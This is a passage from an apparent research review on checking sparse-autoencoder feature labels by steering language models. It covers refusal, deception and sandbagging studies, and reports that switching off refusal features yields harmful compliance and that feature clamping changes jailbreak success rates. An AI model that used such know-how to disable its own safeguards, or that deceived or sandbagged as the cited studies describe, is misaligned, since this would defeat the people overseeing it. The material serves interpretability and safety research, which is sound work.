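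The evidence for a "code error" feature is more thorough. The feature was active on bugs in three programming languages and inactive on typos in English prose. Clamping it high on correct code made Claude invent an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made Claude predict the output the code would have given without the bug, which required Claude to work out a result and not just change its wording.

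These are all selected demonstrations. Templeton and colleagues do not report how many safety features they steered without success, or how often each effect appeared over repeated trials. They report that interesting results usually required activations outside the range seen in the SAE's training data, which they suspect is because related features are normally active together, while steering changes only one. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation. At around 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense.

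### Input features and output features

Huang and colleagues compared labels with effects across many neurons in GPT-2 XL. They swapped activations between real sentences, which avoided unnatural activation strengths. In one task, swapping the activations of neurons with location labels should have changed which capital city the model named.

The team replaced between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer, starting with those whose labels scored best for the concept. On most tasks, this worked no better than choosing neurons at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing the neurons that were most active on the relevant tokens, and least active on others, worked far better than choosing by label. In the first layer, the top 20% chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. Activation on the relevant tokens thus helped identify which groups of neurons mattered, and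 the labels did not preserve that information. However, the groups contained hundreds of neurons, and the team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

*Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Anthropic's follow-up on Claude by Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, found a similar gap for SAE features. It studied how 29 features influence social bias. As Ronge and colleagues report, raising a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's score on a bias test, but features with labels about discrimination did not necessarily change the score in predictable ways. Steering strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's general abilities. Ronge and colleagues object that this range only shows where steering does no harm, since a feature with no influence would also leave those abilities intact.

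Paulo and colleagues wrote labels for effects directly. In intervention scoring, a language model describes what steering a feature does to the output. A scorer model then reads some steered text and some normal text. If $z$ is the description, the score is

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid\text{steered text})-\log p(z\mid\text{normal text})\right]$$

so a good description is one that the scorer finds more probable after reading the steered text. A strong enough push can make any feature's effect easy to describe, for instance by making the model repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed average change in the model's output probabilities.

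In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores. The two scores were for different labels, one describing a feature's inputs and the other its effects, so this is weaker evidence against ordinary labels than if both scores had tested the same label. The result suggests that features whose inputs are hard to describe often have effects that are easy to describe. A search through input labels would tend to miss these features.

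*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) recommends describing a feature using both its inputs and its effects on the model's output. It tests how well descriptions match each of these. Combining the usual top-activation method with two output-based methods gave the best results on both tests. Output-based descriptions were often more abstract than input-based ones.

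Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately. For each feature, they found the 20 tokens in the model's output vocabulary that the feature's direction points towards most strongly. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they steered the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more probable the listed tokens became. They did this for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, 6,800 features in all.

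Few features scored high on both measures. Input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero in the first half of the network, and the reverse was true in the last third. One feature in layer 8, which was active on "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

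Even the few features that scored high on both measures could have unexpected effects. One that pointed most strongly towards "contact" made the model write about lenses.

Features with higher output scores steered better. Without selection, steered passages of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. For features with output scores above 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. This result is partly circular because both measures count the same words. The paper's claim that selection improves steering two to three times is based on comparing its scores on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered answers, with scores published earlier. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own scores for unselected features, the improvement was 1.9 times in one layer and 1.2 times in another.

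The output score is also a poor test of a label like "deception". A feature that made a model answer falsely would change different words on every prompt, so it would probably score close to zero. Arad and colleagues found low scores on both measures in the middle of the network, but Templeton and colleagues found features there that changed Claude's behaviour. A feature with a low output score doesn't promote particular words, though it may still do something more abstract.

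### Do better labels mean better steering?

Wang and colleagues tested whether interpretability and steering performance were related across whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three open models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE's interpretability score was the average accuracy of its labels in a detection test. For the steering score, they steered the model with each of 100 labelled features per SAE while it answered ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the labelled concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

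The average steering scores for the three models were 0.13, 0.17 and 0.14 out of 2. These scores are probably the most direct evidence of how well ordinary labels predict a feature's effects. Steering a typical feature did not bring the labelled concept into an answer that was still fluent and relevant.

SAEs with better labels did tend to steer slightly better. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of SAEs, was 0.298. Leaving ties aside, the share of pairs in which both scores favour the same SAE is

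$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}=\frac{1+0.298}{2}\approx 65\%$$

compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative among the two least sparse groups.

The team then kept only features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40, which is 13% to 41% higher than the scores from selecting by output score. The abstract reports a 52.52% improvement, which appears to be the difference in percentage points between the two methods' gains over no selection. Among the selected features, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which could easily be due to chance.

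Given these correlations, a high average label score is a weak reason to expect an SAE to be useful for control. The correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a poorly labelled one in the same SAE.

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. The basic method worked. Steering with a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" at strength 2 changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Steering also worked with more abstract features, including one labelled as regret, mourning and sadness, which turned cheerful openings into sorrowful stories.

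Steering also exposed wrong labels. The layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" is active on "coffin". The team steered it at −20 on a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The normal model wrote about a coffin, while the steered model used words like "casket". Steering changed the word but not the scene, which fits a feature for the letters "coff". If the team had steered it only on prompts about drinks, any drop in mentions of coffee would have seemed to confirm the label.

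A feature's activation can also depend on context that its label omits. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active after "cup of", including in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they differed in what activated them and in what they did.

Effects also depended on strength, as these examples show.

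| Label | Prompt | Strength | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | 0 | Baseball |
| | | 1 | Soccer |
| | | 2 | Tennis |
| References to the effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 0 | Margarita |
| | | 5 | Coffee |
| | | 6 and 8 | Hot tea, with coffee mentioned later |
| References to pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | 0 | Hummingbird |
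| | | 2, 5 and 10 | American robin |

Ronge and colleagues take the changes to soccer and tea as signs that steering is fragile. They may be right, but they fixed the random seed and show only one continuation for each setting. When a model samples its words, a tiny change in the probabilities can be enough to turn "baseball" into "soccer". Twenty continuations at each strength would show whether steering the tennis feature at low strength tends to produce soccer. The robin result is harder to dismiss as chance, because the answer was the same at three strengths. The team chose these examples, like their others, by hand to show what can go wrong.

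Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. The weak effect in late layers seems to conflict with the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found there, but this may be because the two papers set steering strength differently. Arad and colleagues set it relative to the strongest activation on the prompt, while Ronge and colleagues, according to their appendix, multiply the feature's direction by a chosen number. Ronge and colleagues also observed that activations were larger in deeper layers, so a step of the same size would be relatively weaker there.

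### When steering has no effect

If steering a "deception" feature doesn't change how often the model lies, the label may be wrong, the feature may have no causal effect, or the steering strength or layer may be unsuitable. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features in a model with 9 billion parameters, after discarding those with almost no effect on the output. The share of remaining features that did not respond at any tested strength was 2.7% in layer 20 and 46% in layer 36. In layer 36, then, a failure to respond at the tested strengths would be weak evidence that a feature has no influence.

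The concept may also be split over several features. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across Llama's layers, five of them in layer 18. In Claude, one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to eleven narrower ones in the largest. A larger SAE could have separate features for fraud, flattery and false promises, and steering one would leave the others unchanged. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding related split features can improve steering, and that choosing the features with the highest activation statistics is not the best method.

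Redundancy can hide a feature's effect even when every feature contributes. Suppose that a model lies whenever the total push towards lying is above 8, and four features each contribute 3, for a total of 12. Ablating any one feature leaves 9, so the model still lies, and someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The model stops lying only when at least two are ablated, which brings the total down to 6 or less.

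A null result counts against the label only if there is evidence that steering could have worked. The researcher can check this by raising the strength until the output visibly changes but is still coherent, or by steering a feature with a known effect in the same layer and on the same prompts. The banana feature in the Secret Agenda game was a control of the second kind, though a feature known to change a decision would have been a closer match to lying.

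A test with few trials can also miss a small effect. If the model lies in all 50 steered trials, steering could still prevent up to about 6% of lies, at 95% confidence.

Even a convincing null result from steering is evidence only about the feature's influence on the model's output. The "primary" feature in Gemma was useless for steering, but it was active on the right word. Similarly, a "deception" feature with no influence on lying could still be a good detector of lies, which would be enough for monitoring.

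### When steering works

A positive steering result may reflect only vocabulary. If a feature promotes words such as "secret" and "trick", raising it will produce text about deception, and a judge who looks for the labelled concept will count that as success. Lowering it may remove the words while the model goes on deceiving, just as Llama replaced "coffin" with "casket". Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring an outcome that doesn't depend on those words. Claude's forgetting test measured whether Claude revealed the word it claimed to have forgotten. A test of a sales assistant could check whether the price it states matches the one in its instructions.

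High strengths raise a separate problem, because SAE directions overlap. Suppose that a "secrecy" feature and a "role-play" feature have the same maximum activation $m$, and that their directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.2. Adding five times the maximum of the secrecy feature moves the activation vector along the role-play direction by

$$5m\times0.2=m$$

which is as much as the role-play feature contributes at its own maximum. If the model then plans to lie, it may be playing a villain. Lower strengths reduce this overlap, and steering with random directions helps to rule out general disruption.

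Raising a feature may make a model lie even if the model doesn't use that feature when it lies without steering. Ablating the feature during an unsteered lie is a closer test, because it removes only the activation that was naturally there. Templeton and colleagues raised the "internal conflicts" feature to twice its maximum activation before Claude's answer about the forgotten word. Setting it to zero at the same point would have tested whether its normal activation contributed to the false claim.

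## Steering at many strengths, in groups and against random directions

Researchers often check a label by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat that experiment as one cell in a grid of steering strengths and three kinds of intervention: steering one feature, steering several features at once, and steering along a random direction that distorts the model's activations by the same amount. They tested parts of the grid on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

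To find candidate features, the team asked each model open-ended questions such as "What fascinates you?" and practical ones such as how to change a flat tyre. Qwen answered the open-ended questions in a narrow philosophical vocabulary, and 82% of its answers contained at least one of eight words such as "consciousness" and "reality". The team ranked features by how much more active they were on the open-ended answers than on the practical ones, and kept the top 50.

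Steering at strength $c$ scales the feature's direction to length 1, multiplies it by $c$ and adds the result at every token. Activation vectors had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama, so the team mostly used strengths up to 1,000, 400 and 10. The top-ranked Qwen feature's average activation was only about 12 higher on the philosophical answers than on the practical ones, so most of the strengths tested are probably far outside the features' normal range.

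### One feature at five strengths

The main example is Qwen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature. The team asked Qwen eight questions about its nature, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers to each question at every steering strength. They counted disclaimers by searching for phrases like "as an AI".

| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers flagged as loops or fragments | Word variety (unsteered = 1) | Intact answers |
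|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1 | 93% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Word variety is the number of different words in an answer divided by its total number of words. An answer counts as intact if its word variety is at least 0.6 and no sequence of five words occurs twice.

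With the feature turned up to +500, Qwen often replaced disclaimers with a contemplative voice, as in "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. If the label described the feature's effect, turning the feature up should not make disclaimers rarer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature only around its normal range and misses a second form of behaviour.

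The evidence for that second form is thin in Qwen, because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact. The team's formal rule for identifying a switch also required the feature's typical vocabulary to become much rarer, fewer than 10% of answers to be degenerate, and the new text to be less than twice as surprising to the unsteered model as normal text. The result here did not meet the rule, since the typical vocabulary became more common and the text was 6.8 times as surprising.

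### Why a curve that rises and falls is weak evidence

Even a correctly labelled direction can produce this kind of curve. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified language model in which steering at strength $\alpha$ changes the probability of the next token $z$ from $p_z$ to

$$P_\alpha(z)=\frac{p_z\,e^{\alpha M_z}}{\sum_{z'}p_{z'}\,e^{\alpha M_{z'}}}$$

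where $M_z$ measures how strongly the token is associated with the target concept. Suppose that ordinary words have $M=0$ and a starting probability of 90%, a disclaimer phrase has $M=1$ and 9.9%, and a rarer phrase about the same concept has $M=2$ and 0.1%. At $\alpha=3$, the disclaimer's probability has risen to 60%. At $\alpha=6$, it has fallen to 20%, because the rarer phrase has overtaken it. Steering favours the disclaimer over ordinary words throughout, yet a count of disclaimers would go up and then down.

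Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most individual tokens follow this pattern, while the total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Experiments on eleven language models mostly matched these results. The proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of words, and the experiments used directions computed from contrasting texts instead of SAE features.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including deception and manipulation. As they increased the steering strength, a behaviour on average became more evident at low strengths and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. They derived each direction from prompts written to elicit the behaviour or its opposite, so a label wrongly guessed from top-activating texts cannot explain why the behaviour faded.

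At very high strengths, the added vector can also determine the output regardless of the prompt, because language models rescale the activation vector before choosing a token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering strongly towards "lying" made words about lying, such as "thieves" and "truth", likely, but a model can produce these words without telling a lie.

A drop in the labelled behaviour is therefore informative only if the model instead writes coherent text that we would not have predicted from the label.

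### A cleaner switch in Gemma

Gemma's feature 3997 comes closer to meeting that standard. Its label combines AI self-disclaimers with comparisons to humans. Steering it at −200 cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share written mainly as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Word variety was 98% of the normal level, and 88.9% of the 36 answers were intact.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but at least 61.1% of answers had both. The fall in disclaimers also fits the label, since it came from turning the feature down. The label did not predict the "we" voice, but that voice appeared at negative steering strengths, and an SAE feature is never negative in normal use. The Gemma result is therefore good evidence that a label does not predict the effects of strong negative steering, but much weaker evidence that the label is wrong about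 the feature's ordinary role.

Two other Qwen features help with reading such curves. For these, the team counted answers containing philosophical words.

| Label | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Metaphysical questions | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |

The art feature's effect changes almost steadily with steering strength. When the metaphysics feature was steered at +1000, 88.9% of the answers were loops or strings of unrelated words. Without checking the text, a reader could mistake the change in the feature's curve at that strength for a second kind of behaviour.

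### Degraded text that detectors miss

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen started with a detector for degenerate answers that they describe as standard in such studies. It flags an answer that is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row, or repeats a character 21 times in a row. At a strength of +500, Qwen repeated whole phrases, for instance starting consecutive sentences with "I ponder on the nature". The detector doesn't check for repeated phrases, and it flagged no answers at that strength, although word variety had fallen by more than half.

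Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, can be misleading because repetition is easy to predict and so scores well. In an example from *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), steering a Qwen model towards formal language produced "singular and singularly singular" over and over. The perplexity was only 1.15 times normal, and 1.13 times when a separate Llama model scored the text. A coherent change of voice is hard for the unsteered model to predict, so a limit on perplexity can reject a real change of voice while accepting repetition.

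Benchmark scores can also fail to show that steering has damaged a model's writing. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, mostly stayed within 0.5% of normal even at strengths that made the model's prose incoherent. Picking an answer from a list evidently requires less of the model than writing a paragraph.

Word variety catches recycled phrases but can miss answers that a loop detector flags. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed one group of Qwen features, variety was 1.17 times normal, yet the loop detector flagged 54% of answers. Very short answers may explain the high variety, since they have little room for repetition. Researchers need both measures and should also read a sample of the answers. The team had no human ratings to use in setting their thresholds.

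Damaged text is a particular problem for safety tests because automated judges can mistake it for harmful content. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) switched off features related to refusal and counted how often the model then complied with harmful requests. When they switched off 3,200 features in Gemma 2 9B, only 31% of outputs were coherent. A human reader checked 30 of the incoherent outputs that the judge had marked as unsafe, and none gave meaningful help with anything harmful.

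Filtering out incoherent text did not always remove outputs that failed to carry out the request. With 1,600 features switched off in Gemma 2 2B, one judge rated 47.7% of outputs as coherent and harmful, but a second judge found that only 0.8% carried out the request.

### Suppressing features together

To look for effects that several features share, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the "AI self-disclaimer" feature with two others from Qwen, one labelled as philosophy of mind and the other as wonder and the cosmos. They added the three directions and multiplied the sum by the steering strength.

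Practical answers stayed readable when any one of the three features was suppressed at −500, but when all three were suppressed at −500, some answers kept their layout and lost their content. One tomato soup recipe listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". A detector for such placeholders flagged 7 of 72 answers, including 4 of the 12 recipes.

To test whether any three features would have the same effect, the team chose five other groups of three. These features were active on practical answers but unrelated to the philosophical vocabulary, and each group produced a step of nearly the same size. None of the 360 answers generated with these groups contained placeholders.

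However, the loop detector flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of the other groups' answers, compared with 4.2% of the original group's. The original three features therefore caused a distinctive kind of damage, but not more damage overall. The placeholder detector also searches for patterns such as "Vc." followed by a number, which seem to come from the original group's outputs. A detector built from one group's outputs will tend to flag that group more often than others.

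The comparison with single features is less clear-cut because three directions added together make a bigger step. For unit directions, the length of the sum is

$$\lVert\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2+\mathbf{d}_3\rVert=\sqrt{3+2(c_{12}+c_{13}+c_{23})}$$

where $c_{12}$, $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ are the cosine similarities between pairs of directions. In Qwen these were −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, giving a length of 1.91. Steering the group at −500 was thus about as large a step as steering one feature at −955. The philosophy feature alone at −1000 produced 1 placeholder in 90 answers, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates overlap.

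Step size also made a large difference when the team turned the features up. Steering the group at +500 put philosophical words into 89% of practical answers, while steering the philosophy feature alone at +500 put them into none. At +1000, about the same total step as the group, the philosophy feature put them into 56%.

The results in the other models are similar. In Llama, the loop detector flagged 20.8% of practical answers when a group of three features was suppressed at −10, but none when one feature was suppressed at −10. Suppressing the single feature at −17.9, which equals the group's total step, raised the rate to 12.5%. In Gemma, the rate was 58.3% with the group at +200 and 38.9% with one feature at +400, a slightly larger total step. Much of what looks like an effect of combining features may come from the larger total step.

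Luo and colleagues avoided this problem when testing groups by switching features off without pushing them below zero. They ranked features in Gemma 2 9B by how closely each one's direction matched the difference between the model's activations on requests it refused and on harmful requests it answered. Switching off any single feature led to harmful compliance in at most 4% of cases that the model normally refused. Switching off the top 800 together raised the figure to about 16%.

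The features were chosen by direction rather than by label, so the experiment does not test any particular "refusal" label, but it does show that a correctly labelled refusal feature could have almost no effect on its own.

### Random directions as a control

A large push in any direction can disrupt a model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared features with random directions that distorted the activations equally. They measured distortion by the ratio of the vector's length after steering to its length before, and by the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

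$$\rho=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}'\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert},\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{\mathbf{x}'\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}'\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}$$

| Condition in Qwen | Length ratio | Cosine | Placeholder answers | Flagged as loops or fragments | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature at −1000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Three features at −500 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
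| 50 random directions at −1000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

Placeholders were far rarer with random directions, and most of the six flagged were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The team's confidence intervals treat every answer as independent, although all 72 answers in the group condition came from a single combined direction. It is more cautious to compare directions instead of answers. No random direction produced more than 2 placeholders in 48 answers, so the group ranks first among 51 directions. If the group were no different from the rest, its chance of ranking first would be 1 in 51, or about 2%.

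Random directions did about as much general damage as the features in Qwen, but less in Gemma and Llama (last two columns). At equal step size, the loop detector flagged 58.3% of Gemma's practical answers with the feature group and 1.7% with random directions. In Llama, it flagged 20.8% with the group at −10 and none with random directions.

If a step is at right angles to the original vector, the cosine equals $1/\rho$, so matching both the length ratio and the cosine controls for no more than matching one of them. The values in the table are close to this case. Neither measure shows whether the step points in a direction along which the model's activations normally vary.

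Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared uniformly random directions with random directions that matched how real activations vary. At the same length, the matched directions changed the model's predictions more. SAE features all had more effect than the uniformly random directions, but some had less effect than the matched ones. A feature can therefore have more effect than a uniformly random direction just because it points where activations usually vary.

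The difference between two real activations, taken from unrelated texts, is a stricter control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, averaged 30 such differences for each control direction. They pushed activations along pairs of directions and along mixtures of each pair, and measured how far they had to go before a later layer changed substantially. If $x$ and $y$ are the pushes along the two directions, each as a fraction of the push needed along that direction alone, the boundary roughly follows

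$$x^p+y^p=1$$

When $p=2$, an even mixture has to go exactly as far as either direction alone. The average $p$ was 2.05 for the control directions and 2.28 for the most active SAE features in an early layer of Gemma 2 9B. With $p=2.28$, an even mixture has to go about 4% further. The model thus seems to respond slightly differently to SAE directions than to the control directions, but this doesn't show whether the SAE features' labels are right.

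Steering with a random direction can also change the behaviour that a safety label describes. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random feature reduced refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. If refusals disappear when a researcher steers a "refusal" feature, the same might have happened with almost any other feature. The study's chosen refusal feature raised refusals on unsafe prompts, which is better evidence for its label because the random feature had the opposite effect.

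A control must also act on the same layers as the intervention it is compared with. Luo and colleagues first compared switching off SAE features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B with applying a conventional refusal direction across all layers. At equal total distortion, switching off the features produced 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful compliance than the conventional direction did. When they confined the conventional direction to the same layer, switching off the features produced 3 to 29 points less.

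### How far the results extend to deception and refusal

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened all 50 top-ranked Qwen features for more switches like the one in the disclaimer feature, generating 12,000 answers. The rule they had fixed before the screen flagged one feature. Its steered answers were words separated by commas, which the loop detector missed because the commas kept the words from repeating consecutively.

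A second search, designed afterwards, looked for the largest changes in vocabulary. Two reviewers checked each of the ten strongest candidates, and every reviewer judged the text degenerate. The reviewers were told to reject by default, but separate labellers who did not know which answers were steered also described the steered set as repetitive in eight of the ten cases. The rejected candidates included the art feature, the one that behaved like a dial.

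Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not take this as evidence that such switches are rare. Qwen's text had usually become incoherent by the time steering was strong enough to change its style, so the screen was unlikely to find a coherent switch. Gemma and Llama stayed coherent at some strengths where their style changed, but the team did not run a 50-feature screen on either. Researchers still don't know how often labels miss a second form of behaviour.

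Tests on small models may also overstate the damage that steering does. Luo and colleagues found that switching off refusal features in Gemma 2 2B lowered scores on a school mathematics test by 44 to 50 percentage points more than conventional steering did at equal distortion. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference was at most 9 points. Two of the SAEs in the grid study, those for Qwen and Gemma, were trained on base models and might not fit the chat-tuned versions well.

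Chat models often use stock phrases in both self-disclaimers and refusals, so a researcher can count either by searching for those phrases, though imperfectly. *Look Before You Steer* counted refusals this way and missed 42.5% of those that an independent judge identified. Deception has no stock phrases, and whether an answer is deceptive depends on what information the model has. A researcher sweeping a "deception" feature would therefore need to check separately, at every strength, whether the answers are true.

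*Look Before You Steer* tested features that were active more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features raised refusals by at least ten percentage points at some steering strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 did. The paper had no random-direction control, so it is unknown how many unrelated features would also have passed. If nearly every candidate can raise refusals when steered strongly enough, passing this test is weak evidence for a "refusal" label.

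The features that needed the least steering tended to have neighbours pointing in the refusal direction, so overlap with those neighbours may explain part of their effect.

### Testing a "refusal" feature

For a feature labelled "refusal", a researcher could combine these checks in the following order.

1. **Choose the outcomes.** Use harmful requests that the model normally refuses, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and unrelated tasks such as arithmetic and recipes. Have one judge look for refusals in any wording and another check whether the answer carries out the request.
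2. **Set the strengths.** Record the feature's activation during ordinary refusals. Start by setting it to zero, then try multiples of its normal maximum in both directions.
3. **Check the text at every strength.** Measure loops, repeated phrases and word variety, and read a sample. Exclude strengths at which most answers are damaged. Where refusals rise and then fall, find out what the model writes instead.
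4. **Add controls of equal size in the same layer.** Use differences between real activations, and SAE features that are active on the same prompts but have unrelated labels. With $k$ controls, an ordinary direction has a chance of $1/(k+1)$ of beating them all, so 19 are enough for a 5% threshold.
5. **Test the feature in a group.** Switch it off together with other features related to refusal. Compare the result with unrelated groups of the same size, and with the same group minus this feature.

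The label would have good support if switching the feature off reduced refusals, turning it up increased them, both effects exceeded those of the controls, and the model's answers on arithmetic and recipes remained intact. If refusals fell only when the group was switched off together, and fell less when this feature was left on, it would probably be one of several that contribute to refusal. If the controls changed refusals just as much, the experiment would provide no evidence that the feature has a specific role in refusal.

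## Refusal, sandbagging and self-report studies that depend on feature labels

Some researchers steer a labelled feature to learn, for example, whether a model is hiding an ability or whether its reports about itself are sincere. If turning down a "deception" feature changes the model's answer, this shows that the original answer was deceptive only if the feature makes the model deceive. A mistaken conclusion is less likely when researchers name the feature after its effect on the output than when they name it after the texts that activate it.

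### A refusal feature found by its effect

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They avoided labels based on activating texts because Anthropic's work on social bias had shown that such labels can fail to predict what steering does. Instead, they gave the model one harmful request, which it refused, and listed the 52 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 in turn and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests.

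The team clamped 52 features, all active in the same refusal, to the same value. Feature 22373 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 57.5% to 97%, but 39 of the others lowered the refusal rate, though often only slightly. Activity during a refusal was therefore a poor guide to whether a feature would cause one.

The team then ran the full benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

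| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 55.2% | 76.9% |

Clamping feature 22373 to 12 also reduced the success rate of attacks that lead the model into harmful answers over a long conversation, from 55.9% to 32.6%. A written instruction to behave responsibly did slightly better, at 29.4%, and hardly affected the three benchmarks on the right of the table.

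The name "refusal" could mean that the feature makes the model decline, or that it marks requests the model ought to decline. If steering changes a refusal rate from $r$ to $r'$, the odds of refusing change by a factor of

$$\frac{r'/(1-r')}{r/(1-r)}$$

With feature 22373 at 12, this factor is about 17 for harmful prompts and 34 for harmless ones, so the push towards refusal was no weaker for harmless prompts. Clamping makes this likely because it removes any normal difference in the feature's activation between prompts. The experiment therefore supports the first meaning but does not settle the second. Feature 20528 discriminated better, widening the gap between the two refusal rates from 52 to 60 points, while feature 22373 at 12 narrowed it to 28. The team chose 22373 for the main experiments because it had the strongest effect on harmful prompts.

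Excessive refusal doesn't explain the steered model's losses on unrelated benchmarks, since O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its benchmark answers. On MMLU, the steered model picked answer C much more often than any other. Passing the activations through the SAE without steering left the scores nearly unchanged. The team also clamped a feature that makes the model bring up Western philosophy. This could cause even larger losses than clamping the refusal feature, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

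The paper's abstract suggests that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities. This conclusion depends on feature 22373 representing refusal and little else. The philosophy result and the results at lower strengths point to a simpler explanation, that strong clamping damages the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping one refusal feature to 1.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 72.8% and of harmless ones from 3.1% to 6.9%, while the mathematics score rose slightly. Clamping it to 3 raised refusals of harmful prompts to 82.2%, but the mathematics score fell from 78.9% to 7.1%.

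Clamping features 22373 and 20528 together at 4 also helped protect Phi-3 Mini against an automated attack that appends an optimised string to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while the model's MMLU score fell by only three points. However, the attack strings had been optimised on the unsteered model, so an attacker who knew about the steering might do better.

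These safety gains would hold even if the label "refusal" were wrong, because the team measured them in the model's answers. The claim about entanglement requires the label to be correct.

### A feature that writes the first word

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer because it lacks the information. Of 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ends, and nearly all began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

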